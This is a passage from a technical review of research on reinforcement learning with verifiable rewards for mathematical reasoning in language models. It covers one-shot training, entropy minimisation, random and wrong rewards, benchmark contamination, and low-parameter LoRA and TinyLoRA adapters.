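Training on the sail problem alone gives the two mathematical base models 95% and 87% of the gain they get from the full set. The other four models get between 38% and 65%. Three of those four had already gone through instruction tuning or training on another model's worked solutions, and they gain little from either training set. The DeepSeek model got worse after about 100 steps on one problem but kept improving for longer on four or sixteen. Llama's runs were unstable, and almost all were losing accuracy before step 200. Part of the difference between models may be that the researchers chose the sail problem based on how Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B behaved, and other problems might suit other models better.

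Contamination could also favour Qwen. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) considers it as a possible reason why rewards unrelated to correctness help Qwen2.5 on MATH-500 but not Llama. Qwen's pretraining text included GitHub, where some repositories store benchmark problems beside their solutions. The rival explanation is that Qwen was better at mathematics to begin with, in which case the gains should also appear on problems it can't have seen. AIME 2025 took place after the release of Qwen2.5-Math, but its thirty problems are too few to decide between these explanations. After training on the sail problem, the 1.5B model scored 7.1%, against 5.4% for the format control, a difference of half a problem. The 7B model scored 10.8%, against 6.7% for the control, a difference of a little over one problem.

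### Training with no answer key

Since an entropy bonus alone could lift MATH-500 by more than 20 points, one might ask whether training needs a reward. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, removed it and pushed entropy in the opposite direction. The model writes answers to one problem, and training lowers the average over all written tokens of

Hₜ = −Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ) · log p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

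where v runs over every possible next token. This makes the model more confident in whatever it already favours. The checker supplies no bits at all during training, though Gao and colleagues do use answers beforehand to choose the problem. They sample several attempts at each candidate and take the one whose results vary most between right and wrong, which favours a success rate near 50%. The example they print is the sail problem again.

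Ten training steps with a batch of 64 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 53.0% to 78.8%. The model's average over four mathematics benchmarks, a logic test and a coding test rose from 29.2% to 51.1%, above the 47.7% measured for single-example RLVR. The MATH-500 score is well above the 65.8% that Wang and colleagues got from a format reward on the same model, so the format effect they measured probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

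These are peak results, however, and the method is erratic. Gao and colleagues trained 13,440 models and found that runs with identical settings but different random seeds could differ by a factor of two in their average score on the mathematics benchmarks. They chose their sampling temperature partly because it increases the spread between runs, which gives higher peaks. Scores peaked at around step 10 and then fell while the loss kept improving, so they describe the method as reshaping the model's probabilities rather than teaching it anything.

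The effect of training on a single example also depends on the model. The six-benchmark average for Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 32.0% to 33.1%, and its MATH-500 score dropped from 49.0% to 42.6%. Qwen2.5-7B gained 5.6 points on average, but its instruction-tuned version lost half a point, and a Qwen model that had already been through RLVR lost almost five.

Raising entropy and lowering it thus both help Qwen2.5-Math. Tianle Wang replicated the gain from raising entropy in *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, using the original code, and the MATH-500 score rose from 39.8% to 63.8% by step 60. The gain doesn't last, because the unrestrained entropy bonus eventually makes the model write random text and the score falls to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that lowering entropy is not sufficient for improvement either. A change in confidence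 is therefore unlikely to be the common cause. Wang and colleagues suspect that raising entropy works by fixing the answer format, since its scores come close to those of the format reward. A model that often repeats itself until it reaches the length limit could plausibly benefit from a small change in entropy in either direction, but neither group has tested that.

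## Training on random and wrong rewards

Entropy training uses no rewards. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept the usual training procedure but assigned rewards by coin toss instead of checking the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 when trained with correct rewards.

### Five ways to hand out rewards

Every run used GRPO on DeepScaleR problems, with 16 rollouts on each of 64 problems per step. The runs differed in which rollouts got a reward of 1:

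- Correct answer: rollouts whose final answer matches the answer key.
- Majority vote: rollouts that match the untrained model's most common answer over 64 attempts, right or wrong.
- Wrong answer: the same rule, on a training set that contains only problems where the most common answer is wrong.
- Format: rollouts with anything inside an answer box.
- Random: rollouts that win a coin toss.

The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. These are the gains in percentage points:

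| Reward | Step 150 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Random | 15.6 | 21.4 |
| Format | 22.0 | 13.8 |

Random rewards worked more slowly than the others, and the format reward lost part of its early gain, so which of these two ranks higher depends on when training stops.

Shao and colleagues also assigned rewards at random with probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, and the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points in each run. At 0.001, only about one of the 64 groups in a step contains a reward, and the other 63 contribute nothing to the gradient. At a probability of zero, the model did not change, as expected from the GRPO formula.

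Rewarding wrong answers can still favor useful behavior. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so much of the reasoning that leads to them is sound. A rollout must also reach a readable answer before it can match the rewarded one. Neither explanation applies to rewards assigned by coin toss, which is why most of the later work concentrates on them.

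### Other models, newer problems and other prompts

Few models outside the Qwen family gained from spurious rewards. The two OLMo2 models that Shao and colleagues trained stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards and improved substantially only with correct ones. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained from rewards based on correct answers and on majority votes. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* repeated the experiment on that model, random rewards eventually lowered its score.

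The gains also shrink on problems that Qwen can't have seen. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, correct rewards did clearly better than the substitute rewards, which changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. One problem is worth 3.3 points.

The starting score of 49.4% is questionable because it depends on the prompt. It was measured with Qwen's default prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step and box its answer. When Shao and colleagues instead surrounded the questions with Latin placeholder text, the untrained model scored 68.8%. Training with random rewards for 300 steps under the default prompt raised the score to 70.8%, only two points above that. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports a similar problem with Qwen's chat template, the fixed markup that wraps each question in a dialogue. The template lowers the base model's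 score, and RLVR largely restores it to its level without the template.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers. They argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model with a standard prompt, which requires no further training. Many of the 21.4 points may therefore only make up for a bad prompt. But the objection doesn't explain how random rewards could teach a model to cope with its prompt.

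### Why a coin toss should cancel out

It is tempting to think that random rewards work because most of the rewarded answers are right. But GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the coin penalises right answers as often as it rewards them. Write A for a rollout's advantage. If A does not depend on what the rollout y contains, the average gradient splits into two factors:

E[ A · ∇ log p(y | x; θ) ] = E[A] · E[ ∇ log p(y | x; θ) ] = 0

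The advantages in a group add up to zero, so E[A] is zero, and the product vanishes.

Any single step still moves the weights, because the effects of its random rewards rarely cancel exactly. Over 300 steps, 307,200 rollouts are rewarded at random, and the weights take a random walk. One run might produce a better model by luck. Accuracy is also a nonlinear function of the weights, so steps that average to zero can still change it on average. Neither point explains why Qwen2.5-Math improves so regularly, so Shao and colleagues looked for a bias in the algorithm.

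### GRPO's clipping rule

Each step in these runs produces 1,024 rollouts, which the optimiser uses in eight portions of 128, updating the weights after each. From the second portion on, the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the rollouts. GRPO keeps track of the difference through a ratio for each token:

ρ = p(token; new weights) / p(token; weights that wrote the rollout)

The objective for that token is

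min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit. Shao and colleagues used ε = 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the gradient disappears once ρ exceeds 1.2, since the token has already had its full increase. If the advantage is negative, the gradient disappears once ρ falls below 0.8.

When a coin flip decides each rollout's reward and half the rollouts in a group are rewarded, each advantage is +1 or −1. The two cancel on average as long as ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, so the average push is −0.5. Below 0.8, it removes the downward pushes, so the average is +0.5. Clipping therefore moves a token's probability back toward its old value when it has changed too much.

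Shao and colleagues point out that this pull is lopsided for likely tokens:

| Probability when the model wrote the rollout | Pushed up below | Pushed down above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.016 | 0.024 |

If noise lowers the first token's probability from 0.85 to 0.65, the average update then raises it again. If noise raises it to 0.99, the average update doesn't lower it, because the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. The average update does lower the rare token's probability once it rises above 0.024. The limits reset around the new probabilities at every step, so over many steps likely tokens should become likelier at the expense of rare ones.

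The average probability of the tokens in the model's rollouts rose in a run with clipping and stayed about level in a run without it. To test whether this rise causes the gain, Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. In one, they deleted the rule from the code. In the other two, they changed the batch sizes so that each set of rollouts was used for only one update, which keeps ρ at 1. None of the three produced a reliable gain over several random seeds, while runs with clipping improved consistently.

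That supports the clipping explanation but does not prove it. The runs with altered batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so they may have had too little training. Removing the clipping rule kept the number of updates the same but made training erratic, and some of those runs still reached high accuracy. A model can therefore gain from random rewards without clipping, though less reliably.

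Chen and colleagues reject the clipping account. They derive an upper bound on the average size of the correction that clipping makes and conclude that the correction is too small to act as a learning signal. The constant in their bound is inversely proportional to the smallest probability that the model gives any token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the inverse of that probability is at least 100,000, so the bound is loose for a real model and the argument depends mostly on the experiments. In their analysis, clipping under random rewards lowers the model's entropy. Both groups therefore agree that clipping makes the model more confident, but they disagree about whether this produces the gain.

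### A habit of writing code

Greater confidence helps only if a model's usual way of answering is better than its alternatives. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B usually wrote Python code when answering MATH-500 problems, and was more accurate when it did. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the answers without code. The model could not run the short programs it wrote, so it predicted their output and continued from there. Every type of spurious reward raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, and random rewards raised it to 95.6%.

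If the accuracy of each style stayed fixed while the share of code rose to 95.6%, the overall score would rise from 49.4% to 59.5%, so the shift to code could explain about half of the gain from random rewards. This estimate assumes that code would work equally well on the problems the model previously answered in words, which may be different kinds of problems.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers made models begin every answer by saying they would use Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 64.4%. It lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points and that of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4, so Python helps only models that are good at using it. Rewarding any answer that contained the word "python" also raised the scores of the Qwen2.5-Math models but had little effect on others.

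They then ran the reverse test, giving the spurious rewards only to answers without Python. The format reward no longer helped. The wrong-answer reward raised MATH-500 scores as much as before but helped less on harder contests, and correct rewards still helped. Writing code is therefore one of several useful habits. Another is finishing an answer without getting stuck in a loop. Rewarding answers that don't repeat any string more than ten times also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

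An instruction-tuned OLMo2 model wrote code in 98% of its answers, but was right only 21% of the time with code and 40% without it. The format reward made this model worse. When the researchers gave the format reward only to answers without Python, the model gained 8.9 points. Neither reward depended on whether the answer was right. The effect depended on whether the reward favoured the model's more accurate way of answering.

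With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code rose at first and then fell, while its accuracy in plain language improved. The effect of correct rewards was therefore not just the effect of random rewards plus a small addition.

### Contamination

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains to contamination. On this account, Qwen has memorised answers that a bad prompt keeps it from giving, and almost any training can get it to give them.

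To look for memorised problems, the researchers gave each model the first 60% of a problem's text and counted how often it reproduced the rest word for word:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, often when the text it was given didn't include the question. Llama correctly answered 2.4%. On the newer LiveMathBench, Qwen's figure dropped to 2.0%, so it must already have been trained on much of MATH-500.

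Memorised problems need not be the ones on which random rewards help, so the researchers also trained models on problems that nobody could have memorised. A program generated arithmetic expressions from random integers, fractions, squares and cubes, joined by the four basic operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step expressions and once with ten-step ones. The answers often run to many decimal places, and a strict checker would almost never have found a match. For a model's answer a and the true answer b, they therefore used

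r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

plus a tiny constant in the last denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Training with random rewards was unstable and produced at most marginal gains, which faded as the expressions got longer. Inverted rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. The researchers conclude that random rewards worked on MATH-500 because of contamination, not the model's mathematical strength.

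Their explanation also uses the clipping rule. Memorised text consists of tokens with very high probabilities, which drift upwards because nothing pushes them back down. In the ten-step arithmetic problems, a typical token has a probability near 0.5, with limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so it can hit either limit and does not tend to drift. As further evidence, they compared the wording of Qwen's answers before and after training with random rewards. The overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on ten-step arithmetic, where 1 means identical.

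The arithmetic test is less decisive than the researchers suggest, because novelty is not the only difference between its problems and MATH-500. The test uses long sums with decimal answers, which require exact calculation, are scored with a graded reward, and leave less room for a better choice of method. A model that gains on MATH-500 by writing code more often or finishing its answers might gain nothing on such sums, whether or not it had memorised anything. High overlap in wording could also occur with or without memorisation, since a model that only uses an existing method more often will change its text very little.

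*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies two sets of layers, the Functional Anchor and the Structural Adapter, and argues that they switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. But the study counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. That would include questions the model had learned to solve by a better method. The layers may well matter for the change in answers, but selecting questions this way can't show that the change is recall.

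### Model strength and the choice of task

Chen and colleagues think contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because they also saw gains in the Llama and QwQ families. Their results may differ from the earlier ones on Llama because some of their models were distilled, meaning they had trained on a stronger model's solutions. They propose that the effect of random rewards depends on how often the model is already right. If a model gets seven rollouts in eight right, random rewards can reinforce only one wrong answer, compared with seven if it gets one right. Random rewards should therefore do less damage to a strong model, which leaves more room for improvement. This account is better at explaining why a strong model would lose little than why it would gain 20 points. Chen and colleagues also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards brought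 no consistent gain and sometimes made reasoning worse.

Clay and colleagues trained an OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems. Despite the model's high initial accuracy, its score on GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32% by step 400. Its general knowledge and ability to follow instructions barely declined. The model had become slightly more certain of its answers, and this time the added certainty made them worse.

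The choice of prompts also had a large effect. Clay and colleagues reproduced Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain with 100 mathematics problems. When they switched to 10,000 prompts from people's conversations with a chatbot, the MATH-500 score hardly changed and the score on AMC problems fell. On a similarly broad mix, the OLMo 3 model's entropy rose sharply at around step 400, and its scores in mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following collapsed at the same time. They argue that repetition on a narrow set of prompts pushes a model towards its most common behaviour there, which can raise or lower its score, whereas random rewards on a broad mix gradually erase what it has learned.

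*Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped Llama on two of the study's logic puzzle types, Operation and Counterfactual. Llama and Qwen reasoned differently on these tasks, so a tendency to write Python can't be the common cause of gains from spurious rewards. Whether the model already suits the task seems to matter more than which company made it.

### A proof that the coin says nothing about correctness

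Most of these studies compare finished models that differ in size, training data and style. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, compared successive checkpoints from the pretraining and mid-training of one model, OLMo-2 7B. They wanted to use random rewards as a measuring tool, and first proved that such rewards can't reveal the correct answers.

Let Xₜ be the problem at step t, Hₜ everything that has happened in training so far, Rₜ the reward, and Cₜ whether the rollout is correct. If a coin sets Rₜ independently of the problem, the rollout and the history, then

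I(Rₜ; Cₜ | Hₜ, Xₜ) = 0

The reward therefore carries zero bits about correctness, while an ordinary correctness reward carries up to one. The theorem also shows that replacing the answer key with any other, even one that reverses every verdict, does not change the probability of any possible course of training. To prove this, Mao and colleagues consider two runs with different answer keys but the same random draws. Both runs produce the same first rollouts, get the same coin tosses and make the same update, so their second rollouts also match. The runs stay identical to the end because the procedure never uses the answer key.

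The theorem applies only if no decision about the training depends on the answers, including when to stop and which run to keep. Average results over all runs meet this condition, but a "best of 32 runs" result does not, because the best run is chosen using the test answers. That choice adds only a little information about the answers, at most the five bits needed to identify one run out of 32.

Mao and colleagues use the proof to define what they call reachability. For a model with weights θ and a fixed training budget, it is the highest average score that any permitted training procedure can attain:

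Reach(θ) = max over procedures 𝒜 of E[ score(𝒜(θ)) ]

If we allow any procedure that never uses an answer key, random-reward training qualifies, so its average result is a lower bound on how well the model could do without feedback about correctness.

### The same rollouts for two checkpoints

If random rewards help because a stronger model generates better rollouts, two models should benefit equally from the same rollouts. Mao and colleagues tested this with the OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They generated a set of rollouts with each checkpoint, then trained both checkpoints on each set, using the same coin tosses and starting adapters. They ran each combination of checkpoint and rollouts 16 times for 500 updates and scored the trained models on synthetic word problems in the style of GSM8K.

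| Rollouts written by | Model trained | Score before | Mean gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

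The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set of rollouts, so the quality of the rollouts can't be the only cause. The gain depends at least partly on the model being trained.

The run that reached 80% is remarkable because a model with 2.5% accuracy wrote its training text, but it is an outlier. It gained 66.5 points, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points in the mean gain, while the other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. The last row is better evidence because its mean gain stays near 12 points even without the best run.

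In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the math question in each training prompt with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. A later mid-training checkpoint scored 20.5% on real problems before this training, and the best of 32 runs ended at 68.5%. When the entire prompt was random tokens, no run scored above 23% at any evaluation. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

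In the successful runs, training provided no solvable problems and no meaningful rewards. The model received only an instruction to solve word problems and random updates to its weights, which sometimes made it better at solving them. Memorised training problems can't explain this gain, and neither can memorised test answers, because the test problems were synthetic. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change may be shallow. For example, the model may have learned to produce answers more reliably when it could already work them out.

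### Three stages in the training of OLMo-2

The same team then trained checkpoints from across OLMo-2's development with either correct or random rewards. They describe three stages.

After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, the model was "dormant". Correct rewards added 0.4 points on the synthetic word problems and random rewards added 0.5, both negligible gains.

By the end of pretraining, at 3,896 billion tokens, the model was "receptive". Correct rewards raised its score from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, and all four runs ended between 61.5% and 90.5%. Random rewards added 4.3 points, so almost all of the gain at this stage depended on the rewards being correct.

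Five billion tokens into mid-training, the model became "autodidactic", or self-taught. Random rewards now added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have finished close to where they began, or below it. The effect did not last, and "autodidactic" overstates it, since many checkpoints in this stage gained little or got worse. Over twelve mid-training checkpoints, the mean change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three.

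This instability may help reconcile the study with the flat OLMo2 results in *Spurious Rewards*. Those results came from the finished base model, on different problems, and neighbouring checkpoints can respond very differently to the same coin-flip reward.

Starting accuracy poorly predicted accuracy after training. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. The timing of the stages also varied by task. After 462 billion tokens, correct rewards raised the model's accuracy to 97.5% on questions that require looking up and combining invented facts, but only to 8.5% on word problems. On Python programming, correct and random rewards began to work at about the same point in mid-training. OLMo 3 went through the stages in the same order, though large gains from random rewards came later in mid-training. The smaller SmolLM2 never got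 past the receptive stage.

One plausible explanation is that pretraining had already taught the model enough arithmetic for correct rewards to improve it, and that mid-training on task-focused text then made worked solutions common enough in its responses for random rewards to reinforce them. Mao and colleagues found a similar order with supervised fine-tuning, where ordinary example solutions became effective earlier in pretraining and solutions with the numbers masked worked best later. The pattern is therefore not specific to GRPO or its clipping rule.

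### How much of a gain needs the checker

Random rewards gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 74% of the gain on MATH-500 that correct rewards did, so most of the measured improvement required no information from the checker. For OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining, random rewards gave 5% of the gain on a different test, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the rewards being correct. The final score of a run with correct rewards does not show how much of the gain depended on their correctness, so a run with random rewards is a useful control.

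The cause of the Qwen result is still disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The proposed explanations also overlap more than the disagreements between researchers imply. A model may already often recall memorised solutions, write code or finish its answers, and training could raise its score by making any of these more common. Contamination is a serious problem for MATH-500 in particular, but the results on synthetic problems show that random rewards can raise scores without it. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* concludes that large gains from random rewards need not reflect any new capability.

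Training on random rewards can leave a lot of noise in the weights about which rollouts happened to be rewarded. This noise adds little to the length of the shortest message needed to reproduce the trained weights, because the receiver can regenerate it from the random seed and the sender can leave out the answers.

OLMo-2's 79.5-point gain doesn't show that correct rewards wrote a lot into the model either, only that the marks were indispensable.

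## Adapters with few parameters that match full training

An adapter limits how much information an update can hold, so researchers can use adapters to test how much is needed. If RLVR on an adapter alone scores as well as RLVR on every weight, an update as small as the adapter was enough to reach that score.

### How LoRA works

The most common adapter is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It replaces a weight matrix W, with m rows and n columns, by

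W′ = W + (α / r) · B · A

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α is a constant, often 32. Training changes only A and B, which have r · (m + n) entries between them. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million weights, and its rank-1 adapter has 8,192. Over all the matrices in Llama 3.1 8B, such counts add up to the three million parameters mentioned earlier, less than a twentieth of one percent of the model.

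A rank-1 adapter can change every weight in the matrix, but each row of the change must be a multiple of the single row of A.

Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. The product BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Each piece has the same expected first step, so the average does too. A rank-256 adapter therefore starts learning at the same speed as a rank-1 adapter. At Thinking Machines Lab, the early learning curves for different ranks were so close that the team worried a bug was making the code ignore the rank.

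### Rank 1 against full training

Thinking Machines Lab trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model with RLVR, once on GSM8K and once on MATH. The team avoided Qwen because its pretraining data includes text that improves its mathematics, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. They tried a range of learning rates (how far the optimiser moves the weights per step) for each LoRA rank and for full training, then compared the best results. Every rank down to 1 matched the peak accuracy of full training, within the noise of these runs. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full training did.

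A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mostly harder problems, with answers limited to 8,192 tokens. At the best learning rate for each method, the model improved almost equally fast with adapters and with full training, and it scored about the same on AIME 2024 and 2025. Among the features the team examined, both methods also led to longer answers with more backtracking and self-checking.

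Adapters match full training only under two conditions. The first is a learning rate about ten times higher than full training needs. A fit to learning-rate sweeps on 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a ratio of 9.8 for supervised fine-tuning, and the ratio was about the same in reinforcement learning. Nobody has a good explanation for it. The team's attempt to derive it gave the model's width divided by 2α, which is 64 for a model 4,096 wide with α = 32.

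The other condition is that the adapters cover the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which hold most of the weights. Attention-only adapters did worse, and in supervised training this held even when both kinds had about 250 million parameters each.

mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an independent code repository, reports that LoRA also matched full training on small datasets with Qwen3-4B, again with a learning rate about ten times higher. Gernitis's small experiments with rank-1 adapters, described earlier, suggest the same.

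LoRA doesn't match full training on everything. In supervised fine-tuning at Thinking Machines Lab, low-rank adapters kept up with full training for a while and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that LoRA learned less than full training in continued pretraining on programming and mathematics, with up to 20 billion tokens. The contrast with reinforcement learning fits the count of reward bits, since those datasets supply far more information than a checker does.

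### Small adapters on a budget

*Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result a few months earlier and with much less money. It started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Other groups had already improved this model by full RLVR and released the results. *Tina* repeated five of those projects with LoRA, using the same data and rewards, and tested all the models with the same software. Before RLVR, the starting model averaged 41.2% over six benchmarks in mathematics and science.

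| Project repeated | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| STILL-3 | 44.9 | 48.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 48.7 | 48.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 44.5 | 48.6 |
| Open-RS2 | 41.6 | 50.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.1 | 49.5 |

Reproducing the best of these models costs about nine dollars in computing time.

The table's comparison favors LoRA, because the Tina team tested many saved versions of the model from each of their own runs on the benchmarks and reported the best, while each rival had one released version. They also sampled only one answer per problem, which makes scores on the short exams very noisy. In a comparison of ranks, AIME 2024 accuracy was 46.7% at rank 32 and 20.0% at rank 64, a difference of eight problems out of thirty. The six-benchmark averages for ranks 4 to 64 all lay between 47.0% and 48.9%, with no trend distinguishable from noise. It is safer to conclude that LoRA did about as well as full training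 than that it did better.

The Tina paper suggests that LoRA works well because RLVR mostly teaches the format of reasoning and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. As evidence, it reports that the best saved versions of the model came just before the reward for correct format became unstable and answers stopped getting shorter. That timing is compatible with the hypothesis, but the paper reports no test that distinguishes learning a format from changing knowledge.

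### Where low rank falls short

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, trained the same distilled 1.5B model on about 17,400 problems and concluded that rank 1 is too small. They report an average of 40.5% for both the untrained model and rank 1, 42.3% for rank 8, 43.9% for rank 16, 42.5% for rank 32 and 44.9% for full training.

These runs may not have found a limit on what a rank-1 adapter can hold, for three reasons. First, Yin and colleagues used one learning rate for every method and tried only lower alternatives. If LoRA needs a rate ten times higher than full training, no single rate suits both. Second, the choice of algorithm mattered as much as the rank. Replacing DAPO, the GRPO variant they normally used, with GRPO itself lowered the rank-32 adapter's score to 40.5% too. Third, their averages are not the plain means of the six benchmark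 scores they list, which are 36.6% for the untrained model, 34.5% for rank 1, 36.6% for rank 32 and 38.8% for full training. By that measure full training gained only 2.2 points, which is a small gain to judge adapters against.

In a study from November 2026, large adapters failed and small ones did well. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B on the 5,399 hardest DeepMath problems, with one pass through the data and the same learning rate for every rank:

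| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 77.3 |

A rank-256 adapter can represent everything that a rank-1 adapter can, so its collapse must come from the optimisation, though the exact cause is unclear. Larger batches lowered rank 64 to 8.7%, and sampling 16 answers per problem instead of eight raised rank 256 only to 6.6%. Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model and a different recipe. The smaller differences in the table mean little, because full training averaged 73.2% over three random seeds with a standard deviation of 7.6 points.

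Kazakov and Javat also trained the model on 10,000 logic puzzles. Here a rank-8 LoRA adapter did fall short of full training, scoring 11.8% on held-out puzzles compared with 19.1%. The best result, 20.6%, came from QuanTA, an adapter that builds high-rank changes out of small blocks of numbers. QuanTA trained only 35 million parameters, less than half a percent of the model, so a small parameter count doesn't explain LoRA's lower score, though its low rank might. But each method was run only once, without separate tuning, and the learning rate could again be the cause.

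### From three million parameters to thirteen

LoRA can't go below rank 1, so its smallest adapter grows with the width of the model. Morris and colleagues shrank the adapter further in two steps, by using directions already present in the weights and by sharing parameters between matrices.

Any matrix can be written as a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

with the largest σ first. This is the singular value decomposition. Each term takes the part of the input that lies along the direction v, multiplies it by σ and sends it out along the direction u. Keeping the first r terms gives the truncated decomposition UΣVᵀ, which contains the r directions that the matrix amplifies most.

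An earlier method called LoRA-XS freezes U, Σ and V, and trains only a small matrix R with r rows and r columns:

W′ = W + U Σ R Vᵀ

The entries of R control how much of each strong input direction goes to each strong output direction. LoRA-XS therefore trains r² parameters per matrix, however wide the model is, which is one parameter when r = 1. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven weight matrices in each, so its smallest LoRA-XS adapter has 196 parameters.

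TinyLoRA, the method of Morris and colleagues, doesn't train R directly. It fills k matrices P₁ to Pₖ with random numbers, freezes them, and trains only the coefficients:

R = c₁P₁ + c₂P₂ + … + cₖPₖ

In the main experiments r is 2, so every P is a 2×2 matrix. With one coefficient per weight matrix, the change to W is c₁ · UΣP₁Vᵀ. The product UΣP₁Vᵀ is fixed before training begins, and c₁ sets how strongly it is applied. Several weight matrices can also share the same coefficients. If sixteen neighbouring matrices share one coefficient, the 196 matrices need 13 in total, which make up the 26-byte adapter.

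In tests on smaller models, raising r from 1 to 2 helped slightly, but larger values hurt, even though a larger r keeps more of the matrix's directions. Morris and colleagues suspect that the extra frozen directions make good coefficients harder to find. They also found that giving each matrix its own coefficient works better than having a group of matrices share several coefficients.

### Results with TinyLoRA

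Morris and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Training a single parameter added about four points. The newer Qwen3-8B reached 94.7% with 13 parameters.

They also trained on 8,523 harder problems and tested on six benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The last column here is the adapter's gain divided by the gain from full training:

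| Model | Untrained average | Parameters trained | Average after training | Full training | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 16 | 37.1 | 48.0 | 29% |
| | | 252 | 45.0 | | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 13 | 50.1 | 55.2 | 66% |
| | | 196 | 53.2 | | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2 | 196 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 29% |
| | | 392 | 52.8 | | 70% |
| | | 100,352 | 55.0 | | 80% |

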